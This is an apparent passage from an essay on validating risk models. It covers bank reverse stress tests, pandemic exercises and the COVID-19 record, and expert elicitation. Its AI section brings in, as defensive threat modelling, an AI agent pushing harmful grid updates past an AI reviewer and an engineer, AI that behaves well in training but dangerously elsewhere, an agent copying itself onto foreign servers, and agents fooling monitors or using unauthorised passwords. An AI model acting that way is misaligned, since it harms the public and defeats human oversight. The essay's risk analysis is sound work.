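This scenario is about 13 times as plausible as the one with only an unemployment shock and about 3,000 times as plausible as the one with only a house-price shock. The bank's overall chance of failure is 0.13 percent, the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 3.

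But unemployment and house prices often get worse together. Analysts allow for this with the Mahalanobis distance, which counts a combination of shocks as closer if those shocks tend to occur together. For two shocks with correlation r,

distance² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ (1 − r²)

and the closest failure is at

x = 15 × (4 + 3r) ÷ (25 + 24r)

y = 15 × (3 + 4r) ÷ (25 + 24r)

With a correlation of 0.5, the most plausible failure moves to about (2.23, 2.03), its distance falls to 2.47, and the chance of failure rises fivefold to 0.68 percent. This increase comes from the assumption about how the shocks move together, since the bank's loans and the probability of each shock on its own haven't changed.

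A validator should therefore ask where the correlation came from. Haldane pointed out that correlations between asset prices rise towards 1 in a crisis, so an estimate from calm years will be too low. In this example, a correlation of 1 would give a 1.6 percent chance of failure, 12 times the figure for independent shocks.

A scenario's plausibility is also easy to confuse with the chance of failure. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) scores a scenario by the chance of any combination of shocks at least as far from normal conditions as the scenario itself. If the shocks are independent, (2.4, 1.8) scores 1.1 percent, about eight times the chance of failure, because the score also counts extreme good news. With ten shocks instead of two, a scenario at distance 3 would score 53 percent, while the chance of failure would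 still be 0.13 percent.

### Without the normal distribution

Market moves have heavy tails, which a Student's t distribution can represent. Glasserman and colleagues say it often fits market data well with 5 to 7 degrees of freedom (fewer degrees mean heavier tails). *A Triptych Approach for Reverse Stress Testing of Complex Portfolios* (2019) explains that the Mahalanobis distance also works for this distribution. The most plausible failure is therefore the same as before, but its probability changes. The last row of the table uses 5 degrees of freedom and the same standard deviations as before.

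| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most plausible failure (x, y) | (2.4, 1.8) | (2.23, 2.03) |
| Distance | 3.0 | 2.47 |
| Chance of failure, normal distribution | 0.13% | 0.68% |
| Chance of failure, Student's t | 0.59% | 1.2% |

Correlation and fat tails together raise the risk ninefold.

Other methods assume less about the shape of the distribution. Glasserman and colleagues keep only the past observations in which the loss reached the failure level and estimate the average shocks among them. When tails are fat, that average is more extreme than the most plausible failure, so they multiply it by about 0.80 to 0.86 for typical market data. The method needs past losses as large as the failure, or an extrapolation from smaller ones. A trading desk may have such losses in its records, but a bank that has never come close to failing would have to extrapolate.

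*Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas* (2024) uses copulas, which describe how shocks move together, apart from how large each one tends to be. Copulas can allow shocks to be more closely linked in a crisis than in calm times. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (Sparviero and Viola, 2026) starts with a single shock to one kind of asset and estimates what would probably happen to the others. One version of the method bases these estimates on similar moments in the market's past.

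Whichever method they use, analysts should consider more than one scenario. Hurlin and colleagues also collect every failing scenario that is nearly as plausible as the most plausible one. In the example with independent shocks, failing scenarios at least half as plausible as (2.4, 1.8) range from (1.7, 2.7), mainly a housing crash, to (3.1, 0.9), mainly an unemployment crisis. A bank that prepared only for (2.4, 1.8) might be badly prepared for either.

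### The European Central Bank's 2026 exercise

In December 2025 the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, announced a reverse stress test of geopolitical risk. Each of 110 banks had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would lower its Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio by at least 3 percentage points. The CET1 ratio counts only the highest-quality capital, mainly common shares and retained profits. A bank at 16 percent would have to describe how it could fall to 13 percent or lower.

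The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) explains the choice of 300 basis points. Over the past 15 to 20 years, when a European Union country's banks lost capital in a given year, the median loss was about 225 to 250 basis points. The ECB wanted a loss a little worse than that but not extreme. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

A definition of failure is easy to get wrong. Hurlin and colleagues designed their method for this exercise, but their formula lowers the ratio by 3 percent of its starting value, not by 3 percentage points. For a bank at 16 percent, the threshold is then 15.5 percent instead of 13, so a much milder crisis would count as a failure.

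Even 13 percent is far above the 4.5 percent minimum. The ECB was testing a bad year that banks should survive, whereas the UK rule concerns the failure of the business.

The banks' scenarios included wars, sanctions, cyberattacks, political instability and interruptions to trade or energy supplies. Some led to a recession and others to stagflation, in which output falls while prices rise. Interest rates went up in some scenarios and down in others. A single official scenario would have left out most of this variety.

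The banks' response plans were much more alike. Among the banks, 59 percent would cut dividends or other payments to investors, 50 percent would reduce or stop new business, and 40 percent would sell loans or other assets. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but if more than 40 banks try to sell loans in the same month, they will struggle to find buyers at a good price. If half the banks stop lending, more of their customers may go bankrupt, which would increase the losses the banks were trying to limit.

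Many banks also treated the loss of capital and the loss of cash as almost separate problems. Supervisors measure a bank's cash position with the liquidity coverage ratio, which compares the assets it could quickly turn into cash with the money likely to leave in 30 days of stress. In the banks' scenarios, the median ratio fell only from 186 to 163 percent over a year, still well above the 100 percent minimum, and several banks projected no meaningful strain. But depositors who see a bank lose that much capital may rush to withdraw their money, as the run on Silicon Valley Bank showed. A scenario that stops at the capital loss can therefore miss how the bank would fail.

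### Is the bank safe, or is the model insensitive?

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. If a bank needs a shock too large to be statistically plausible, the ECB says that either the bank may be low-risk or its model may not respond enough to worsening conditions.

Suppose one bank's model predicts that its capital ratio will drop by 0.75 points for each 1 percent fall in economic output. The bank reaches the target if output falls by 4 percent. Another bank's model predicts a drop of 0.25 points, so that bank reaches the target only if output falls by 12 percent. The second bank may have safer borrowers, or it may have fitted its model to a period when few borrowers defaulted.

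A validator can feed the second model the figures from a real recession. If output fell by 5 percent, the model would predict a loss of 1.25 points. If the bank actually lost 3 points, the model is too insensitive and the bank is less safe than it looks. Frame and colleagues found this fault in the old model for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A reverse stress test with that model would have required an enormous fall in house prices to produce a failure, and someone could easily have taken this as proof of safety.

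Losses that move in the wrong direction can also reveal an error in the model. The ECB found a few cases in which a bank's projected loan losses fell as conditions got worse. An ordinary stress test can expose this too, but a reverse test makes it harder to overlook because the bank has to identify enough losses to reach the target.

### A reverse test for an AI deployment

At least one AI developer already works backwards in the same way, though without the probabilities. Its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), starts from catastrophic outcomes and maps "the potential causal pathways that could produce them". The developer then sets its risk thresholds according to how much an AI system would uniquely enable one of those pathways.

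In an invented example, a power company lets an AI agent write and install software updates for the computers that control its substations. A second AI system reviews each update, and an engineer then approves it. The validator starts by defining the harm as a blackout that leaves a million people without electricity for three days.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with a far worse outcome, but its checklist also applies here. The AI system must have the ability and permission to do the damage, it must misbehave, and the safeguards must fail. We can add ordinary mistakes and manipulation by outsiders, since either could cause the same blackout.

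| What the blackout needs | Assumption that would prevent it | How to check the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can change many substations at once | It can reach only two a day | Inspect its permissions every week |
| The agent installs a harmful update | Testing would have revealed the tendency | Keep testing it on a copy of the real network |
| The AI reviewer passes the update | The reviewer catches the agent's mistakes | Plant faulty updates and count the misses |
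| The engineer approves it | The engineer reads the code | Plant a faulty update with a reassuring summary |
| Staff can't restore the old software quickly | They can do it by hand in four hours | Hold a drill without the agent |

The next task is to look for causes that the conditions share. If the agent and the reviewer are copies of the same AI system, they will probably miss the same errors. If the engineer relies on the reviewer's summary, the engineer's approval adds little protection. And if the agent also maintains the backup servers, the update that damages the substations could damage the backups too. A single flaw in the AI system could then cause four of the five conditions.

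*Safety Cases* (2024) proposes a structure for arguing that an AI system is safe. Under this structure, developers examine how each part of the system could cause an unacceptable outcome alone, and then how the parts could cause one by interacting.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much shared causes can matter. If ten safeguards each fail independently one time in ten, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, so nine of the safeguards add nothing.

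They then compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three techniques that fit easily into current training methods share almost all their weaknesses: training an AI system on people's ratings of its answers, on an AI system's ratings, or on answers from a weaker system. Six of the seven techniques could fail if an AI system learned to behave well in training but dangerously elsewhere. Dung and Mai argued for these conclusions rather than measuring failures, and they call the analysis exploratory. It still gives a validator a reason to reject a safety case that multiplies the techniques' failure rates as if the failures were independent.

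### What is lost without a joint distribution

A joint distribution gives the probability of every combination of shocks. We had one in the bank example, so we could rank the failures by plausibility. Nobody has one for the power company's safeguards, and the ranking of the routes to failure can depend on that distribution.

Suppose one route to the blackout needs a single rare failure, with a chance of 1 in 500. Another needs three failures, each with a chance of 1 in 10. If the three are independent, the second route has a chance of 1 in 1,000, and the company should worry more about the rare failure. But if each failure raises the chance of the next one to 1 in 2, the second route has a chance of 1 in 40, which makes it more than 12 times as likely as the first. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the failures are independent before deciding which route to block first.

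The ECB's exercise has a similar gap. It asked banks for the scenario most relevant to them rather than the most likely one, so the results don't show which crisis to expect. *The ECB's geopolitical stress test needs a price*, an academic's article in Central Banking, argues that only a market could establish what insurance against such losses should cost, and no such market exists.

The power company can still monitor its list of assumptions without knowing any probabilities. If someone gives the agent access to every substation at once, the first assumption no longer holds, and the company should review the deployment that day. The company can also use the list to decide which changes are worth making. It could use a different AI system as the reviewer or take the backups away from the agent, and both changes help no matter which route is most likely.

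Some of the checks also produce data on how failures are correlated. Suppose the company plants 200 faulty updates, and the reviewer and the engineer each miss 20. If they fail independently, about 2 updates should get past both of them. If 15 do, the engineer is probably relying on the reviewer. The company then has a rough estimate of one correlation, at least for the kinds of fault it planted.

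### Failures that nobody imagined

People can work backwards only to causes they can think of. Some banks in the ECB's exercise focused mainly on tariffs, according to Risk.net's *Crisis?*. In late February 2026, less than three months after the ECB set the task, war in Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz threatened energy supplies. About a quarter of the banks did name a Middle East conflict, but some of them may have been responding to the news, because the exercise was still under way when the strait closed.

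The objection is right about causes, but a bank can prepare for some of the effects without guessing the cause. A closed strait, a pipeline explosion and a trade embargo could all make energy expensive and bankrupt the same factories. The power company can likewise practise restoring its software by hand without knowing whether an AI agent, a criminal or a programming mistake will damage it. Safeguards close to the failure cover more causes, including ones nobody has listed, and working backwards tends to find these safeguards first.

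A computer search can find combinations of shocks that nobody imagined, but it can't find a shock that the modellers left out of the model. Tests that try to break an AI system's safeguards have a similar limit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that an attack nobody tried might have exposed a failure, and considers such tests better at finding weaknesses than at guaranteeing safety.

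When a team works backwards from the harm and finds only absurd routes to it, either the deployment is safe or the team isn't good at finding routes. The ECB raised the same question about banks.

A second team can help estimate how many routes the first team missed if it starts from the same harm without seeing the first team's list. Suppose team A finds 12 routes to the blackout and team B finds 10, with 4 on both lists. Team B found a third of the routes on team A's list. If it also found a third of all the routes, there are about 30 in total. The two teams together have listed 18, so about 12 are missing. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the teams search independently, but people who have read the same papers tend to overlook the same things, so the number of missing routes is probably higher than 12.

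## Pandemic exercises and rankings checked against COVID-19

Validators can rarely compare an imagined failure with a real one, but COVID-19 made this possible for pandemic planning. In the few years before it, the United Kingdom and the United States each rehearsed a severe influenza pandemic. In October 2019, researchers ranked 195 countries by pandemic preparedness. COVID-19 appeared about two months later, so we can check both exercises and the ranking against what happened.

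In a preparedness exercise, officials act out their response to an invented emergency. The organisers choose the scenario, as in a stress test, and usually the death toll too, so the exercise doesn't predict how many people would die. It produces a list of weaknesses, such as an emergency plan that relies on an office that has closed. A validator can check whether those weaknesses appeared in the real event and whether the event exposed any that the list missed. But if officials fix a weakness in time, it won't appear, and a useful warning will look like a false alarm.

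### Exercise Cygnus

The UK held Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016, with more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and six prisons. The organisers' report, Public Health England's *Annex B* (2020), describes a scenario set in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and could cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. In the scenario, the government had ordered a vaccine that had not yet arrived. Participants worked from their usual offices where possible, contacted each other by phone and email, and prepared for four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's emergency committee.

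The organisers judged the command structure sound but the country's plans and capacity "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". They listed 22 lessons. Nobody had an overview of all the plans, and some plans and organisations named in the 2011 national strategy no longer existed. Some organisations relied on what staff remembered of the 2009 influenza pandemic. Local planners doubted that social care could take all the patients hospitals intended to discharge to free up beds.

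In spring 2020, English hospitals discharged thousands of patients into care homes. Local planners had been right to worry about this step, but their concern was capacity, and infection among residents turned out to be the bigger problem.

In October 2020 the government said it had accepted and acted on all 22 recommendations, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the parliamentary record, *Tuesday 20th October 2020* (2020). For example, it had drafted an influenza bill that it could quickly adapt into emergency legislation for COVID-19, which was a real benefit of the exercise. But the organisers had also suggested reviewing the 2011 strategy, and the government did not replace it until March 2026, with its *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026). A validator should therefore check what changed after an exercise rather than count the recommendations the government accepted.

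### Crimson Contagion

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran a series of exercises in 2019, ending with a four-day exercise in August, according to a presentation by the City of Chicago (2019). In the scenario, a bird flu called H7N9 had begun to spread steadily between people. HuffPost reported that the fictional outbreak started in China, tourists carried it abroad, and officials expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia that cites the HHS draft report, also lists 7.7 million hospital admissions and 586,000 deaths.

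The draft report warned that the government lacked the money to respond to a severe influenza pandemic, that participants were unsure which federal agency did what, and that HHS had trouble giving hospitals accurate information. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. The administration also had very little time, since HHS dated the final version, the *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), January 2020, the month the World Health Organization (WHO) declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

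The United States had recorded more than 700,000 COVID-19 deaths by December 2021 (Patel and Sridhar, 2021, *Toward better pandemic preparedness*). That is fairly close to the 586,000 in the organisers' scenario, but a scenario's death toll is an assumption, so the match doesn't show that they could predict a pandemic. The warning about unclear roles is a better test, and it held up, because states followed different strategies in 2020 and federal rules delayed testing. Still, a warning this broad would probably come true in almost any emergency involving 50 states and a dozen federal agencies.

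### The UK Inquiry and the single worst case

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry examined the country's preparations in its first report, published in July 2024. British officials had planned for a "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible version of each danger. For pandemics, they had relied on a single scenario, influenza. According to NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 public inquiry module 1 report* (2024), the Inquiry also criticised them for planning to deal with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread.

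Cygnus had both limitations. The government said the exercise was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or to find ways of stopping widespread transmission. It started in week seven, so it left out the period when stopping the disease might still have been possible. PLAWIUK's *UK Government 'failed' public leading to more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (2024) quotes the Inquiry's finding that the UK had not rehearsed mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns before COVID-19. The Inquiry also found that officials "virtually abandoned" the 2011 plan as soon as they had to use it.

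The Cygnus scenario was severe enough. It assumed more deaths than the roughly 140,000 the UK had recorded by late 2021, though the UK would have recorded more without lockdowns, which nobody had rehearsed. The mistake was in what the exercise left out, as it was when the Federal Reserve's severe scenario omitted rising interest rates.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry had the advantage of hindsight. Most pandemics since 1918 had been influenza, so influenza was a sensible first scenario to rehearse. But the 2003 SARS outbreak had already shown that a new coronavirus could spread between countries, which was a good reason to rehearse a second. According to its *About this module*, the Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios and holding a UK-wide exercise at least every three years.

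### Exercise Pegasus

The UK's next national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place on three days in September and October 2025. The scenario was a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 4th November 2025* (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. The three days covered the disease's emergence, attempts to contain it, and efforts to limit the damage, so participants faced the early decisions that Cygnus skipped. The government planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for 2026.

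Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 25th March 2026* (2026) records that ministers called Pegasus the largest non-military exercise ever held in the UK. Its size doesn't show how well it worked. The government used early findings in its 2026 strategy and promised a full report for winter 2026. Until outsiders can read it, they can judge the exercise's design but not whether it exposed the right weaknesses.

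A preparatory exercise called Solaris had already drawn complaints from 17 local emergency groups about inconsistent guidance and a lack of resources, according to The MJ's *Pandemic pandemonium*. Cygnus had exposed similar problems nine years earlier. If these problems appear again in the Pegasus report, that will be evidence that the earlier fixes didn't work.

Pegasus also used a single scenario. The government expects the exercise's lessons to apply to other diseases, which is plausible for problems such as inconsistent guidance. It is less plausible for protective equipment, because a disease that spreads through the air needs different precautions from one that spreads through insect bites.

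### Ranking 195 countries

The Global Health Security Index scores countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published it in October 2019, with research by The Economist Intelligence Unit. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country using only public information, according to NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). They found that fewer than 5 percent of countries required a test of their emergency operations centre at least once a year.

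The average score on the Global Health Security Index was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK came second, but both went on to have very high death tolls. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) published an early test in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, comparing the scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale from −1 to 1, so countries with higher scores tended to have more reported deaths per million.

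The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied that ranking first didn't mean the United States was adequately prepared. It pointed out that the country had ranked 175th for access to healthcare and scored zero for public confidence in government. Both weaknesses were in the original index, so this explanation wasn't invented afterwards. But ranking countries by preparedness encourages readers to expect that the top countries will do better.

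### How the correlation changed sign

Haider and colleagues had already found a likely explanation. After they adjusted for other factors, the index no longer predicted deaths in either direction, but each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 percent higher. Rich countries tend to have high scores and old populations. They also record deaths more completely, which makes them look worse when reported deaths are compared.

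Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in data from 183 countries. They used excess deaths, the number above what a country would expect in normal times, because these include COVID-19 deaths that nobody diagnosed. They then calculated

mortality ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died at the US rate

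An invented example of two countries, each with 10 million people, shows how this can reverse a comparison. Country A has a high preparedness score, an old population and good records. Country B has a low score, a young population and poor records.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Excess deaths | 18,000 | 15,000 |
| Deaths expected for its age structure | 24,000 | 8,800 |
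| Mortality ratio | 0.75 | 1.7 |

Country A looks five times as bad as country B on reported deaths and slightly worse on excess deaths. After adjustment for age, country B did more than twice as badly as country A.

In the real data, the correlation between the index and excess deaths per person was 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. After the adjustment for age, it was −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. The relationship remained after Ledesma and colleagues allowed for national income.

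Their conclusion that the study "confirms" the benefit of preparedness is too strong, because the result depended on whose estimates of excess deaths they used. The relationship appeared with estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a US research centre, but disappeared when they switched to estimates from the WHO or The Economist. Many poor countries don't register deaths reliably, so all three groups use statistical models to fill the gaps. In countries with index scores below 40, IHME's figures were generally two to three times the WHO's.

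In the invented example, suppose another team estimates 6,000 excess deaths in country B instead of 15,000. The ratio falls from 1.7 to 0.68, and country B has done slightly better than country A after all.

Ledesma and colleagues argue that the other two sets of estimates may rely too much on reported deaths, and cite a study in Zambia that found the real toll was ten times the reported one. The Zambian finding is a reason to expect large corrections, but it doesn't show that IHME's corrections are the right size. Three of the eight researchers also worked for NTI, though they published the result that weakened their case.

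### Other dates and other comparisons

The date of the comparison can matter as much as the measure of deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with reported death rates in the UK and major European Union countries. The correlation was 0.52 early in the pandemic, had disappeared by the end of 2020, and was −0.55 by July 2021. Checks of the index in mid-2020 and mid-2021 could therefore have reached opposite conclusions. One likely reason for the change is that early deaths depended partly on where infected travellers happened to arrive.

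A newer study suggests that the index may mostly measure how rich and well governed a country is. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used 59 countries with complete monthly death records, which greatly reduced the need to estimate missing deaths. Across all 59, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analyzed separately, the relationship was not statistically significant in most years. Smaller groups make a real effect harder to detect, so this doesn't prove that preparedness is useless, but a health minister can't assume that raising the country's score will save lives.

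The individual parts of the index show the same pattern. In the data that Ledesma and colleagues used, "risk environment", which covers politics, inequality and infrastructure, had the strongest correlation with the age-adjusted ratio of the six main categories, at −0.59. The correlation for whether a country exercised its response plans was only −0.12, which could easily be chance. This is weak evidence about exercises, because the index records whether a country held one, not whether anyone fixed the problems it exposed.

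The early finding that prepared countries did worse probably came from differences in population age, reporting and timing. The later finding that they did better is more plausible, but we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from preparedness itself. For a fair test, a validator should choose the measure of deaths, the countries, the adjustments and the end date before seeing the results, because there are otherwise enough defensible choices to support almost any conclusion.

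Even a clear result for COVID-19 would not validate the ranking for the next pandemic. The 183 countries provide many observations, but all of the same pandemic. COVID-19 mainly killed old people, whereas the 1918 influenza also killed many young adults. Against a disease like that, a country with a young population would lose its advantage, and different preparations might matter most.

### Exercises for an AI crisis

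Researchers have begun to rehearse AI crises too. The *AI 2027* team, for example, ran about 25 role-playing exercises. Such an exercise can reveal a missing step in a scenario. Players might discover that a government has no legal power to make a company switch off an AI system.

But 25 exercises don't give the probability of a catastrophe. If the governments failed to cooperate in 20 of them, that wouldn't mean an 80 percent chance of failure in reality, because the result would also depend on the rules, the starting point and the players.

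Organisers of AI exercises can avoid some of the mistakes made with Cygnus. A government might, for example, rehearse its response to an AI agent that has copied itself onto servers in several countries. If the exercise begins when a minister hears the news, it can't test whether anyone would have noticed the agent or whether the AI company would have reported it. At least some exercises should start earlier, and others should have a different cause, such as criminals stealing an AI system.

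Exercises can also measure delays that a risk model has to assume. Suppose the model assumes that officials take at most an hour to reach someone with the authority to shut the system down, but in the exercise they take nine. The modeller should then change the assumption, and can compare the new figure with the delay in a real but minor incident. Nine hours may still be optimistic, because participants in a planned exercise have usually set aside time for it.

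A ranking of AI developers based on their published safety policies would have the same weakness as the health index, because a policy doesn't show what a company will do under pressure. Checking the ranking against reported incidents could also mislead, because developers that monitor their systems closely report more incidents, just as countries with good records report more deaths.

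## Seventh step: elicit expert judgment and test the experts

After using the record, the near misses and the exercises, a modeller will still lack some numbers, such as the probability that an AI agent which has fooled one monitor will also fool the next. In an expert elicitation, an analyst follows a formal procedure to obtain estimates of these numbers from several experts and combine them. The analyst can also test the experts on questions with known answers, which lets a validator check the experts' accuracy.

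### How an elicitation works

The analyst first defines the quantity precisely enough that a stranger could later look up the answer. For example, the vague question "How dangerous will AI agents be in 2027?" could become "In how many published cases in 2027 will an AI agent have used a password that nobody gave it?", though the answer will depend on what companies choose to publish.

Next the analyst chooses the experts. A good panel includes people who disagree, because twenty experts who trained together and read the same papers will share many errors, as climate models with shared code do.

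Each expert gives a range for each quantity, commonly as 5, 50 and 95 percent values. The expert thinks the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below the 5 percent value, and likewise for the other two. The experts then compare their reasons and answer again, and the analyst combines the results.

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously without meeting, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers, usually over two or three rounds. Anonymity stops a famous professor from dominating the group, but people may still move their answers towards the middle of the group's range because it feels safer.

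The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) lets experts talk to each other between two private rounds of estimates. For each quantity, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The discussion should clear up misunderstandings, such as two experts reading the question differently, but they don't have to agree. The analyst usually averages the final estimates.

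Both methods normally give the best and worst judges on the panel equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. An analyst can also use the IDEA protocol for the discussion and then Cooke's model to weight the answers.

### Cooke's classical model

Experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe the method as treating experts as statistical hypotheses. The hypothesis is that an expert's stated probabilities are right.

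The three values divide the possible answers to each question into four bins. If the hypothesis is true, the correct answer should fall in the bins with probabilities of 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent. The analyst counts how many answers actually fell in each bin. With N questions, s for the share of answers in a bin and p for the share that should be there, the formula in Cooke (2016), *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, is

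2 × N × (sum over the four bins of s × ln(s ÷ p))

An empty bin contributes zero. This is the same calculation as Kupiec's test of bank risk models, with four bins instead of two.

Suppose Ann and Ben, two invented experts, each answer ten questions. Ann's bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3 correct answers, so the truth fell outside her 90 percent range six times out of ten. Her result is

20 × (0.3 × ln 6 + 0.2 × ln 0.44 + 0.2 × ln 0.44 + 0.3 × ln 6) = 15.0

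Ben's bins contain 0, 5, 4 and 1, which gives 1.50. The calibration score is the chance that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a result at least this bad, which the analyst finds using the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Ann scores about 0.002 and Ben about 0.68. The best possible score with ten questions is about 0.83, because the expected counts include halves and the actual counts must be whole numbers.

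Experts could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke's model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by a little, usually 10 percent, at each end. If r is the share of this interval that a bin covers, the score for the question is

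sum over the four bins of p × ln(p ÷ r)

Suppose the interval runs from 0 to 100. Ann answers 40, 50 and 60, which scores 1.15. Ben answers 20, 50 and 80, which scores 0.23. The analyst averages this score over all the questions and multiplies it by the calibration score to get the expert's weight. If Ann and Ben's ranges are like this throughout, the result is:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.002 | 0.68 |
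| Information score | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Product | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| Share of the weight | 1% | 99% |

Ann's ranges are a third as wide as Ben's, but this hardly helps her. Calibration scores often differ by a factor of thousands, while information scores rarely differ by more than a factor of ten, so calibration almost always determines the weights.

The final answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. The analyst can also give no weight to experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off, choosing the cut-off that gives the combined answer the best score on the same test. Cooke requires a cut-off because without one, experts could sometimes improve their expected score by stating probabilities they don't believe.

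### Does weighting the experts help?

Most experts do badly on these tests. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) recalculated the scores of 453 experts from 45 published studies and found that 75 percent scored below 0.05. That is a good reason to test experts, but it doesn't show that weighting them by their scores gives better answers than a plain average.

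Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared the weighted answer with the plain average in 33 studies, on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity. The weighted answer did better in 32 of them, but this is weak evidence because it was tested on the same questions used to set the weights.

A fairer test set the weights with about 80 percent of the questions and scored the result on the rest. A study with ten questions allows 45 ways to choose the eight, and the test covered them all. Performance weights beat the plain average in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that lopsided would happen about once in a thousand times. The performance-weighted score was typically 1.4 times that of the plain average, down from 3.4 times on the original questions.

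The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the weighted answers had about twice the information score of the plain average but only 75 percent of its calibration score. A company choosing between two products may well accept that tradeoff. A regulator who has to certify that a risk is below a limit should probably prefer the plain average's wider, better calibrated range.

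This evidence is open to objection because Cooke invented the method and the comparison uses the method's own scoring rule, a problem that *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raised about earlier comparisons. But performance weights have also done well on a different measure. In an earlier analysis by Justin Eggstaff and colleagues, the weighted median was closer to the truth than the plain average's median in 74 percent of 75 million held-out predictions. These predictions reused the same few dozen studies, so they provide far less independent evidence than their number suggests.

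The result also depends on how the tester splits the questions. When the tester used 20 percent of the questions to set the weights, performance weights won in only 19 of the 33 studies, which could easily be chance. Robert Clemen, an early critic, held out one question at a time and found that performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, which could also be chance.

Colson and Cooke argue that holding out one question is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80 percent of the time and another says 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they get equal weight, and the combined answer is 50 percent. If the tester holds out one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second on the remaining tosses, and the combined answer gives the held-out tail a probability of only 32 percent. Holding out a head causes the same problem in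 reverse. This is a convincing defence against Clemen's test, but it doesn't show how large the advantage of performance weights is.

More recently, Calleo objected that the calibration score assumes the questions are independent. If six questions ask about terrorist attacks in six regions and a worldwide surge surprises everyone, the score counts one mistake as six. In Calleo's simulations, a test using the standard score rejected up to 68 percent of well-calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5 percent. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though the estimate depended on how Calleo modelled the links between questions.

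Correcting the scores did not improve the combined forecasts in the simulations, because clearly worse experts still got less weight when the test was too harsh on everyone. Removing the cut-off reduced the error to 13 to 19 percent below that of a plain average. With the cut-off, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and the result was little better than the plain average. This is a reason to report results with and without the cut-off, although Colson and Cooke found that the cut-off improved scores on the questions used to set it.

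### Ice sheets and sea level

Climate scientists used Cooke's model to estimate how fast the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will shrink, a question their computer models handle badly. Parts of the ice sheets could flow into the sea much faster than anyone has observed, and nobody knows how much warming that would take.

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise from structured expert judgment*, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues (2019) questioned 22 specialists at workshops in the United States and Europe. The specialists answered calibration questions, then gave 5, 50 and 95 percent values for snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea. They did this separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. The combined estimates of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2100 were:

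| Warming | 50% value | 95% value |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With 5°C of warming, melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater bring the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise above two metres. The uncertainty grows quickly after that. Resources' *Iceman cometh* gives a 90 percent range for the ice sheets' contribution by 2300 from a fall of 9 cm to a rise of 9.7 metres.

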